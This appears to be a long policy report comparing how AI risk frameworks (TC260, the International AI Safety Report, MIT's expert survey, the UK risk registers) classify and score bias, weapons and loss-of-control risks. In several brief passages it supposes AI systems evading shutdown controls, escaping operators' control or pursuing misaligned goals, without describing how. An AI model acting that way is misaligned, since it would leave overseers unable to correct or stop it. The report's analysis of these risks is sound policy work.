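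The countermeasures for AI that escapes human control are now more specific. According to Sheehan and Singer, they include keeping the final decision with people at critical stages and letting operators use circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. These measures fit the risk better than the earlier emergency controls in key sectors, but they would still have to work on a system that was trying to avoid them.

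Version 2.0 also introduces five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. According to SESEC, the grade depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Intelligence and scale may affect the probability and severity of harm, but they do not measure either directly.

Suppose a regulator is grading a hiring tool used by thousands of employers and an advanced biology assistant used by a few laboratories. The hiring tool would score higher on scale and the biology assistant on intelligence. The weight the regulator gave each factor would determine which received the higher grade.

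Sheehan and Singer call the grading system "relatively high-level" and say regulators in each sector are meant to adapt it. This approach suits hiring or medical tools better than a general chatbot, which does not belong to one sector and which anyone could ask about weapons. China's announcement was also cautious, describing the drafters as "exploring" ways to grade risk, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

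Neither version of the framework is binding. However, Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States will. Some standards for labelling AI-generated content, which TC260 had planned in order to implement version 1.0, were in force by the time version 2.0 appeared. Ten days after that release, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

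Sheehan and Singer say China's binding AI rules have mostly aimed to control politically sensitive content, with discrimination, privacy and jobs as secondary concerns. They do not expect this to change, even though version 2.0 of the framework pays more attention to weapons and human control. For a company in China, the binding rules are therefore a better guide to regulators' priorities than the framework's list of nearly thirty risks.

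### The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by cause

In their 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues sort eight topics into three categories:

- Malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
- Malfunctions: reliability problems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

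The International AI Safety Report groups risks broadly by how harm comes about. In malicious use, a person intends the harm. In a malfunction, the system does something its developer or user did not want. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across a society. The EU AI Act uses that term in a different sense.

Harms of very different sizes fall in the same category. Online scams and biological weapons are both malicious use, and an unreliable chatbot and a model that nobody can shut down are both malfunctions. The catastrophic risks are therefore spread across more than one category.

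### What changes when bias is a malfunction

Bias could fit any of the three categories. NIST put it under malfunction in its optional grouping. In the 2026 scheme, that would put bias with loss of control and apart from weapons. This makes sense for developers, because bias and loss of control both involve a model behaving in ways they did not want, and they can respond to both by testing the model, retraining it and monitoring it after release.

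The label fits less well when nothing has gone wrong technically. A model trained on an employer's past decisions might rank women lower because the employer used to reject them. It would be reproducing its data accurately, so a company looking for a fault might not find one. The company would have to decide that the result itself was unfair.

Other kinds of discrimination belong in other categories. An employer who instructs a model to reject older applicants is misusing it. If hundreds of employers rely on one model and all turn down the same person, the harm comes from how widely the model is used. A developer that treated bias only as a malfunction could fix its model and leave both problems unsolved. TC260 lists bias twice, which at least separates flaws in a model from deliberate use of it to discriminate.

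### Why bias lost its section

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 International AI Safety Report to frontier risks and dropped bias, but the report still covers risks short of catastrophe. These include AI's effects on jobs, as well as scams and sexual images made without consent, which already cause documented harm.

The change resembles the narrow reading of the EU AI Act, which easily excludes bias because much weaker systems also discriminate. But older models also gave unreliable answers, and the section on reliability stayed. The choice of which risks to exclude is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and the research on dialect would be a reason to include bias.

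Bengio and colleagues also treat evidence differently than NIST does. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. They therefore give loss of control its own section even though the evidence on it is incomplete.

The International AI Safety Report does not rank its eight topics. It is meant to give institutions enough information to act in proportion to each risk's severity and likelihood. The report places no duties on companies, but it could still influence them through drafters who borrow from it. A drafter who started from the 2026 table of contents would find sections on biological weapons and loss of control but none on bias.

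### Five documents and three designs

Four of the five documents below are essentially flat lists, although both TC260 and Bengio et al. group their entries, and TC260 has begun to grade them. Only the EU code has a mandatory core, and none of the five is purely open.

| Document | Design | Bias | CBRN | Loss of control | Who ranks the risks | Duty on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Flat list | One of twelve entries | One of twelve entries | No entry | The company | None; voluntary |
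| EU code, safety chapter | Mandatory core plus open types | An example for companies to draw on | In the core | In the core | The drafters choose the core; the company judges the rest | Signatories must assess the core |
| Hiroshima Process code | Flat list | An example within one of seven entries | First of seven entries | Only self-replication | The company | None; voluntary |
| TC260 framework | Flat list in groups, with grades since version 2.0 | Both a technical flaw and a social effect in version 1.0 | A real-world risk | An ethical risk in version 1.0, apparently a derivative one in version 2.0 | Sector regulators, if they adapt the grades | None until standards or rules follow |
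| International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues | Flat list in three groups | Covered in 2025; no section in 2026 | Malicious use, for biological and chemical risks | A malfunction | Nobody | None; evidence only |

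## Can bias and weapons risks be scored on one scale?

None of the documents so far gives a company a working method for comparing a biased model with one that helps build a weapon, though TC260's grades come closest. A company can still score both risks, but the two common methods can disagree about which is larger, and the answer depends mostly on a probability that nobody can measure.

### Two ways to calculate a score

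A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. The user picks a band for each, and many organisations then multiply the two band numbers, which gives scores from 1 to 25 in a five-by-five matrix. Pickering explains in *Risk Matrices* that people use the result to rank risks, to justify a proposal, and to show afterwards that a safeguard has reduced a risk.

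Expected loss does without the bands and simply multiplies the probability of a harm by its cost.

The following example is invented. A biased lending model overcharges 40,000 people by $2,500 each, every year, so the harm is certain and comes to $100 million a year. The other risk is an attack with a weapon that an AI model helped to build. It has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year and would cost $1 trillion. The company uses this matrix:

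| Band | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Below $10 million |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $10 million to $1 billion |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| 4 | 50% to 90% | $10 billion to $100 billion |
| 5 | Above 90% | Above $100 billion |

Biased lending scores 5 x 2 = 10 and the attack scores 1 x 5 = 5, so biased lending ranks higher on the matrix. But the attack ranks higher by expected loss, which is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, ten times the expected loss from biased lending. The next table shows the comparison if the attack is less likely than the company thought.

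| Yearly chance of the attack | Matrix scores (lending, attack) | Expected loss from lending | Expected loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10, 5 | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 0.01% | 10, 5 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 0.001% | 10, 5 | $100 million | $10 million |

The attack has the higher expected loss in the top row, the two risks are equal in the middle row, and lending has the higher expected loss in the bottom row. The matrix scores are the same in all three rows because all three probabilities fall in the lowest band. The matrix agrees with expected loss only in the bottom row, and that agreement is a coincidence.

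### What goes wrong in a matrix

Wide bands give very different losses the same score, an effect that Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls range compression. In the example, a certain loss of $10 million and a certain loss of $900 million both score 10. Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare perhaps fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

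He also found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when more frequent harms tend to be less severe, as is roughly the case with bias and weapons.

A matrix with two bands on each side can rank risks worse than random. Suppose chance and loss both run from 0 to 1, and the bands divide at 0.5. A risk that is high on one side and low on the other rates "medium", and a risk that is low on both rates "low". A risk with a chance of 0.7 and a loss of 0.05 is therefore medium, although its expected loss is only 0.035. A risk with a chance of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 is low, although its expected loss is 0.14, four times as much. Chance and loss add up to 0.75 for both risks, and among all risks with that sum, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one. Using the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk from this group would always give the wrong answer, whereas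 a coin toss would be right half the time.

One problem is that band numbers are ordinal. They give an order but not a distance, so band 5 is not five times band 1. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects cases where this leads to illogical rankings, including Cox's example of two fuel-leak hazards.

A company can fix the scoring by making each band ten times the one below and adding the band numbers instead of multiplying them. Suppose likelihood runs from band 1, a yearly chance of 0.001%, to band 6, certainty, and loss runs from band 1, $1 million, to band 7, $1 trillion. The lending risk then scores 6 + 3 = 9. The attack scores 3 + 7 = 10 at a chance of 0.1%, 9 at 0.01% and 8 at 0.001%. The two risks now rank in order of expected loss in all three cases, but the company still has to know which likelihood band the attack belongs in.

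Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, accepts many of the limitations of risk matrices but argues that they produce quick results in a workshop, give some consistency, and prompt discussion that can be more useful than the rating. This is a reasonable argument for getting a fairness specialist and a biosecurity specialist to explain their ratings to each other, but a weaker one for using the score to set a budget. The consistency is also limited, since Cox points out that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings.

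### A probability nobody can measure

The bank in the example can count overcharged customers in its own records, but no record could show whether the yearly chance of the attack is 0.1% or 0.001%. Ten years without an attack would be 99% likely in the first case and 99.99% likely in the second, so a quiet decade is almost no evidence either way. It would take about 30,000 years without an attack to be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.01%, the level at which the two risks are equal. Models also change every year, so even a long record would be weak evidence about the next one.

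The usual substitute is to break the attack into steps and estimate each. If ten people a year try, 1% of them build a working weapon with a model's help, and 1% of those carry out the attack, the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1%. If one of these guesses is ten times too high, the attack and the lending risk have the same expected loss. If all three are ten times too high, the chance falls to 0.0001% and the expected loss to $1 million.

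A fair estimate for the attack might therefore be $1 million to $1 billion a year, a range that contains the lending risk's $100 million. With the same figures and no arithmetic errors, a company that plans for the worst case would rank the attack first, while one that acts on the best-supported estimate might rank lending first.

### What a total leaves out

Expected loss does not depend on who bears the harm. If a random billing error cost 40,000 customers $2,500 each, the total would be the same as for the biased model. But the biased model singles people out by a trait such as ethnicity, which equality law may forbid. Using a total also lets gains to some customers offset losses to others in ways the law would not allow. If the model saved other customers $200 million a year, there would be a net benefit of $100 million, and the bank would have no reason, on this measure, to fix the bias.

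Totals can understate the attack too. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, but an economy could absorb $1 billion annually for a thousand years more easily than $1 trillion at once. People buy insurance for the same reason, even though premiums cost more on average than claims pay out.

Counting deaths in dollars also requires choosing a value for each life. If the trillion dollars stands for 100,000 deaths valued at $10 million each, lowering that value to $1 million would cut the attack's expected loss to $100 million and make the two risks equal.

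The size of a risk also does not show where to spend money, and Cox argues that the categories in a matrix cannot either. Suppose $10 million could either remove 80% of the overcharging, which saves $80 million a year, or reduce the chance of an attack by one hundredth, which saves $10 million of the $1 billion. The company should fix lending first, even though the attack is the larger risk. If the same money could halve the chance of an attack, it would save $500 million, and the company should address the attack first.

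### Alternatives to one scale

A company can avoid a common score by setting a separate threshold for each risk, in that risk's own units. For lending, it might allow a gap of no more than 0.1 percentage points between the interest rates of equally creditworthy groups. For weapons, it might refuse to release a model that helps novices complete key laboratory steps. This is close to the acceptance criteria in the EU code. Neither limit requires a dollar value for a life, and the weapons limit depends on a test result instead of the probability of an attack. But thresholds do not rank the risks, so if a model fails both tests and the team can fix only one problem this month, the team needs another way to choose. A company can also be strict about one risk and lax about the other without noticing, because the limits are in different units.

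Multi-criteria scoring keeps one scale but counts more than money. The company scores each risk on several criteria and gives each criterion a weight. In this invented case, the scores run from 1 to 5:

| | Expected loss | Unfair burden on one group | Hard to undo | Total with weights of 50%, 20%, 30% | Total with weights of 20%, 60%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased lending | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
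| Weapons attack | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The attack ranks first under one set of weights and lending ranks first under the other. Weighting is more open than a plain total because anyone can see the weights and object to them. But no evidence can show that 20% is the right weight for unfairness, and a manager who knows the scores in advance can choose weights that produce the answer they want. Weighting also has the ordinal problem again, because it treats the scores as real quantities.

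Another approach is to set minimum duties for every risk before ranking any of them. A company might test for each risk, name a person responsible for it and report incidents, then spend the rest of its budget on the risks it considers largest. This prevents a low score from ending all work on bias or weapons. But the cost grows with the number of risks. If a company has $1 million for testing and the minimum is $50,000 per risk, NIST's twelve risks would cost $600,000, and a list of 24 would exceed the budget. Companies may also treat the minimum as all they need to do.

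Some researchers describe risks without scoring them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares six risks along seven dimensions and maps one way each could lead to disaster, but it assigns no probabilities or severities. Such a description can help a company choose safeguards for a risk, but not decide which risk to deal with first.

A company that has to cover both bias and weapons would probably do best to combine these methods, setting a minimum and a threshold for each risk and using expected loss only where it has good numbers, such as when choosing between two bias problems. Someone would still have to decide between bias and weapons when money runs short, and would have to present that decision as a judgment rather than a calculation.

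### How 272 experts scored 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used expert judgement to put unlike risks on one scale. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so 100 were eligible to rate unfair discrimination, 84 to rate weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 to rate misalignment, which means AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

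The 24 categories come from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT database that draws on 74 earlier frameworks. They fall into seven groups: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems. Two categories cover bias, one for unfair discrimination and one for unequal performance across groups. CBRN weapons share a category with cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The misalignment category is the closest to loss of control. A separate category for dangerous capabilities covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident.

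For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. They did this once for business as usual and once for a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, defined the levels for ten types of harm. Three of them are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
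|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
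| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression on a global scale |

Each row treats different kinds of harm as equally severe. Level 4, for instance, equates apartheid-like conditions with a loss of a few hundred million dollars, a comparison many people would reject. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries in a row may not be equivalent. When a risk could cause several types of harm, experts used the highest level that applied.

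MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates a risk's score, called expected severity, by multiplying each level by its share of the points and adding the results. In its example, a risk with 20 points on level 1, 30 on level 2, 30 on level 3, 15 on level 4 and 5 on level 5 scores 2.55.

Expected severity can rank risks differently from expected loss. Over five years, the hypothetical lending risk would certainly cost $500 million, which is level 4, so it would score 4. The attack has about a 0.5% chance of happening in that time. With 99.5% of the probability on level 1 and 0.5% on level 5, it would score 1.02, yet its expected loss is about $5 billion, ten times that of lending. The rankings differ because the average counts level 5 as five times level 1, although the financial loss is at least ten million times as large.

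### Where bias, dangerous capabilities and misalignment ranked

Saeri and colleagues also reported the share of points on the catastrophic level, which is a better guide to rare disasters. The table lists the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual, plus misalignment and unfair discrimination.

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
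|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |
| Unfair discrimination | Outside the top five | Above 5% | 5% to 10% |

Experts gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, but false information made the top five because they put more of its points on the middle levels. The ranking therefore depends on the measure. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online chart of the results, lets readers sort the risks by either measure.

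Two risks can have similar average severity but very different chances of catastrophe. One expert rating discrimination put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophe, for an expected severity of 3.3. The panel's expected severity for weapons and cyberattacks was only slightly higher, at 3.49, but included a 21% chance of catastrophe.

The team also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation, disinformation, loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities. Discrimination and misalignment were again outside the top five. Overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with twentieth by expected severity.

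The experts therefore ranked discrimination below weapons, but they did not consistently rank present harms below potential catastrophes. They gave false information, which already causes harm, a higher expected severity than misalignment. Even with mitigations in place, they put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for environmental harm and inequality, but not for misalignment.

### How far the experts agreed

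Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most matched it exactly. They applied this test to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but not to ratings of severity. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

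The typical severity estimate was close to "substantial", but experts differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks without a historical record, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. The invented attack poses the same difficulty, and experts cannot remove it by reading each other's reasons. The order within the top five also means little, because the scores differ by at most 0.05 and the 95% confidence interval for the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) overlaps with the one for false information (8.9% to 18.1%).

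### What limits the study

The panel's probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths. The team says its results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms.

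A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, and 1% of a $100 billion loss is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, ten times the invented lending risk. If the experts' figure is ten times too high, the two risks are equal, and a larger error would reverse their ranking.

The team also compares its results with a threshold. It cites US dam safety guidelines to argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks are at or above that level. If the estimates are right, this is a strong reason to act, but the threshold does not help a company choose where to begin, because most of the risks meet or exceed it. The study also did not examine which safeguards work or what they cost, so it cannot show where money would do the most good.

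The scale also affects the results. After a pilot test, the team raised the minimum for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some existing damage already exceeded the old minimum. This left a gap, so a $50 billion loss had no level. A security disaster was also easier to imagine at the top of the scale than a gradual social change, which may have lowered the ratings for slow harms.

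For bias, experts also had to decide what to compare the harm with. One discussed a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain patients, so those patients are less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The expert suggested that dozens to hundreds of people might die this way each year. But without the formula, the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance would not cover. If so, it is unclear how many of those deaths the formula causes, and the answer could change the level of harm an expert chooses.

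## What do national risk registers show about listing slow and sudden risks together?

Governments were comparing unlike risks before AI developers had to. According to Tech Monitor, the UK has published a National Risk Register since 2008. The register puts floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and bank failures on one chart, which emergency planners call an all-hazards approach. Until 2020 it covered both chronic risks, which do damage continuously over years, and acute risks, which strike as separate events. The government then dropped the chronic risks and later covered them in a separate document.

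The UK Government published the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

### How one chart holds a flood and a terrorist attack

A detailed account of the method is in the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025). Each risk goes through the same steps:

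1. A government department or agency owns the risk and is responsible for assessing it.
2. The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of the event once highly unlikely versions have been set aside.
3. The owner estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts.
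4. The owner scores the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The seven scores are then combined into one.
5. Experts from industry, charities, universities and government challenge the result.

The scenario rule is meant to stop officials from comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others, according to internal guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published.

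These are the bands for likelihood, with two of the measures of impact:

| Score | Chance in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each band is several times larger than the one below it, which avoids some of the problems with evenly spaced scores. But the top bands have no upper limit, so a harm that is certain to continue, such as bias in a model already in use, would get the same likelihood score as an event with a 30% chance. An attack that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed two million.

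The two time periods also distort the comparison. The government uses the shorter one for malicious threats because they change faster. An attack with a 0.8% chance over two years has a chance of about 2% over five years if the threat stays constant, enough to move it up a band. If the register had separate entries for AI, a terrorist's use of a model would be assessed over two years and a model's accidental escape from its operators' control over five.

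The register sensibly splits a risk that varies greatly in size into separate entries. It has three for CBRN attacks, and in 2025 it rated larger-scale attacks catastrophic, medium-scale ones moderate and smaller-scale ones limited. NIST's profile has a single CBRN entry, so a company using it could average the severity of a small poisoning and an epidemic without noticing.

None of the seven dimensions measures unequal treatment. Departments collect information on how each scenario would affect vulnerable people, but they record it in words next to the score. A flood that mainly hurt poor tenants would therefore score the same as one that spread the same damage evenly across the population. The UK Government now has a panel of outside experts to consider how emergencies create new vulnerabilities or worsen existing inequalities.

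### What the government does with the ranking

The chart helps emergency planners and businesses compare risks, but the government does not plan for them strictly in ranked order. Much of its planning is for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land or the loss of electricity. National stockpiles and specialist response teams are useful whatever caused the emergency, so the government can also prepare for events that are not on the list.

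Listing slow and sudden risks together also reduces the damage from a wrong score. The failure of water infrastructure moved from the lowest impact band in the 2025 edition to the highest in 2026, because further analysis had found much larger effects on essential services. A company that had planned only for the top of the 2025 chart would have ignored a risk that the government now considers catastrophic.

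The same approach would work only partly for AI. An epidemic started with a model's help would need the same hospitals and vaccines as a natural one, so its consequences overlap with those of other risks in the register. Biased hiring and an epidemic have no consequences in common. The measures a developer can use for both are mostly procedural, such as access for outside testers, incident reports and the power to withdraw a model.

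### Why chronic risks left the register

The government has given several reasons for separating acute and chronic risks. It wanted to keep the register usable for emergency planners. An acute risk may need an emergency response, while a chronic one needs changes in policy or strategy. The register's method also works poorly for chronic risks. Assessors can estimate the chance of a major flood within five years, but estimating the chance of climate change is not informative because it is already happening.

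Some risks don't fit neatly into the definitions of acute and chronic. Drought and poor air quality build up slowly, but the 2025 register listed both as acute risks. Animal disease is in the register as a set of possible outbreaks and on the chronic list as a long-term problem.

The UK's national risk register last included chronic risks in its 2020 edition. After a new edition replaced it in August 2023, chronic risks had no equivalent public assessment for just under two years. When the 2025 register came out that January, the separate assessment of chronic risks was still classified, and the government published only a list of titles. The public version, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, followed on 8 July 2025. Departments did not necessarily neglect these risks in the meantime, since climate change and drug-resistant infections have policies of their own.

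### How the separate assessment works

The *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 risks in seven themes, from terrorism and fraud to plant pests and skills shortages. It has no scores for likelihood or impact. For each risk, officials and outside experts describe the evidence, who is vulnerable, what might reduce the harm, and how the risk could develop in the short and longer term. They used workshops and existing government scenarios for the parts about the future.

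They then mapped how the risks affect one another, which gives a rough way to set priorities without scores. Weak international institutions directly affect more of the other risks than anything else on the list, so strengthening them might reduce several problems at once. The dominance of a few technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks make it worse, so the researchers conclude that it needs measures aimed at it specifically. A weakness of counting links is that a faint effect counts as much as a strong one.

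Organisations that use the analysis still have to rank. The government suggests that they:

- pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random;
- write scenarios in which the risks combine, and follow one of them from a year ahead to twenty years or more;
- choose their three most important responses.

The random choice is meant to stop people from considering only the risks they already worry about. An AI developer could easily copy this unusual suggestion. A team that would otherwise always start with weapons would sometimes have to work through a scenario about dialect or disability.

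### Where AI falls

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, with implications "spanning chronic and acute" risks. The government used the same phrase in the 2025 edition, where its examples were harmful misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a loss of economic competitiveness. It did not mention bias, weapons or loss of control in that passage. The 2026 guide lists the evolving impact of AI as an example of a chronic risk.

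The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers far more, including biased outputs that lead to unfair decisions, privacy, copyright, fraud, sexual images of children, cyber attacks, jobs and energy use. It warns that the effects could be particularly harmful for vulnerable groups because of biases around race, gender, ability and class. A diagram links AI to the acute risk of a CBRN attack, since frontier AI might help to design bioweapons. The entry does not name loss of control, although it mentions that AI may advance faster than safety measures.

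The authors say they focused on frontier AI, but they still included bias. Bengio and colleagues cited the same focus as their reason for leaving bias out of their 2026 report, so a focus on frontier AI does not by itself determine whether a report covers bias.

Loss of control appears in a third document. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include it. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that AI was a chronic risk and that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not promise to add them to the national register.

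The 2026 edition has seven new risks, as Defence Online (2026) reported, and the guide covers them all. None is about losing control of an AI system. Four are about data, digital systems and a cyber attack on water supplies. The others are interference in democracy, disruption of the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network.

| AI risk | Main UK list | How the government assesses it there |
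|---|---|---|
| Bias | *Chronic Risks Analysis* | Description, without a score |
| Help with CBRN weapons | National Risk Register, within CBRN attacks generally | Scores for likelihood and impact |
| Loss of control | The science department's AI risk register | Scenarios; Jarvis did not describe the method |

The UK therefore uses three documents to cover what a combined framework covers in one. Classing AI as a chronic risk is reasonable for bias and job losses, but it fits loss of control less well, because that could happen suddenly and need an emergency response. In October 2026, US agencies issued guidance for control incidents that are closer to the UK's definition of an acute risk.

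The government links the lists in one way. Whenever officials update the register, the owner of each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to it and make it worse. The department responsible for the risk of cyber attacks, for example, has to consider that AI makes them faster and easier to launch. An AI developer could use the same rule. If its model works poorly in Welsh, its refusals to help with weapons might also be less reliable in Welsh, so a test for bias could expose a security problem.

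### What Parliament's reviewers found

A House of Lords committee reviewed the UK's system in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). It heard 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions, according to CSIC, a Cambridge engineering centre. The committee concluded that Covid-19 had shown the system to be "deficient and too inflexible", and it criticised the government's approach as centralised and opaque (UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*). It also found weak preparation for unlikely but very damaging events, and thought the government spent too much time reacting to crises and too little on long-term planning.

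The committee's chair gave the clearest example when he opened a debate on the report in January 2023. Officials had ranked a pandemic in the highest tier of security risks, but they expected influenza and had told the committee that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. He put the number of deaths by then at some 211,000 (Parallel Parliament, 2023). On the 2025 scale, 100 deaths scores 3, and 211,000 is more than 200 times the threshold for a 5.

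The register ranked the risk correctly but planned for the wrong scenario. An AI company can make the same mistake if it puts weapons first on its list and then tests its models against the wrong kind of attack. Rules that exclude highly unlikely versions of an event also tend to exclude the extreme cases, which are most of the concern with loss of control.

The committee wanted the government to rely less on predicting separate risks and more on general preparedness. PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks* describes this as a change to a more holistic system. The change would make the ranking less important, but it would suit slow harms less well. General preparedness helps people cope with any disaster, but it does little for someone who keeps being turned down for loans.

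### The government's reply

In March 2022 the UK Government replied that it agreed with the "spirit" of the report. It accepted many of the recommendations, promised to consider others, and said it had already identified many of the improvements itself. It accepted in principle a forum where trade and professional bodies would discuss each national assessment, according to Airmic's *Business to participate in preparing for extreme risks* (2022).

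Some later changes address the committee's criticisms, though the government mostly attributes them to Covid-19 and the public inquiry into it. Officials now use several different scenarios instead of one for some risks, and update the assessment whenever the evidence changes instead of waiting for a new edition. The 2026 pandemic scenario is an unknown pathogen that causes illness in up to half the population, with a 5% to 25% chance of occurring within five years.

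The *Chronic Risks Analysis* answers the complaint about long-term planning, but it is weaker on responsibility because its AI entry does not name a department that owns the risk. The entry's examples of mitigation include the AI Security Institute and a laboratory for AI in the health service, though the document cautions that the mitigations it lists may not represent current policy. The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, whereas it can revise its assessment of acute risks at any time.

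### How far the precedent applies to AI developers

The case for measuring slow and sudden harms differently also applies to AI. A five-year probability is useful for assessing the risk of an attack, but it is almost useless for bias, which is already present and should be measured by how large it is and whom it harms. A company that plotted both on the UK's chart would get a false comparison.

The case for listing slow and sudden risks in separate documents is weaker for AI than for national risks. The UK's emergency planners do not run its climate policy, so two documents suit two groups of readers. An AI developer makes one decision about whether to release a model, which may be biased and also able to explain how to culture a pathogen. If the developer covers bias in a separate document, the people making that decision may never read it.

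National registers also mostly cover events that the government did not cause and cannot stop. If a department scores flooding too low, there are fewer pumps and the department gains little, whereas a developer that gives its own model a low score can sell it sooner. UK departments also score their own risks and may have reasons to play them down, so the government brings in outside experts to challenge the scores. Companies need that challenge more because they have more to gain from a low score.

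The government also has to answer to Parliament for its lists. A minister makes an annual statement on resilience, and the MP who asked about loss of control had a reply within five days. The reply was close to a refusal, but it disclosed where the government records the risk. A customer or job applicant cannot require a developer to explain why it left bias off its list. In the EU, the AI Office can ask a signatory of the code for its reasons, but the company does not have to publish them.

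## Which of the listed risks do AI developers work on most?

Nearly all the safety policies that leading AI developers publish for their most capable models cover weapons and cyber attacks, but only one in six covers discrimination. In the annual reports and other public documents of large companies, though, discrimination is the AI risk that comes up most often. The answer therefore depends partly on which documents a researcher counts. Test results are a better guide to what developers do, but developers publish few of them on bias, and the largest count of test results leaves out weapons. Spending might be the best guide, but the teams that counted promises and tests did not measure it.

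### What the safety frameworks cover

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish one. Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the developer strengthens its security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors use in real time.

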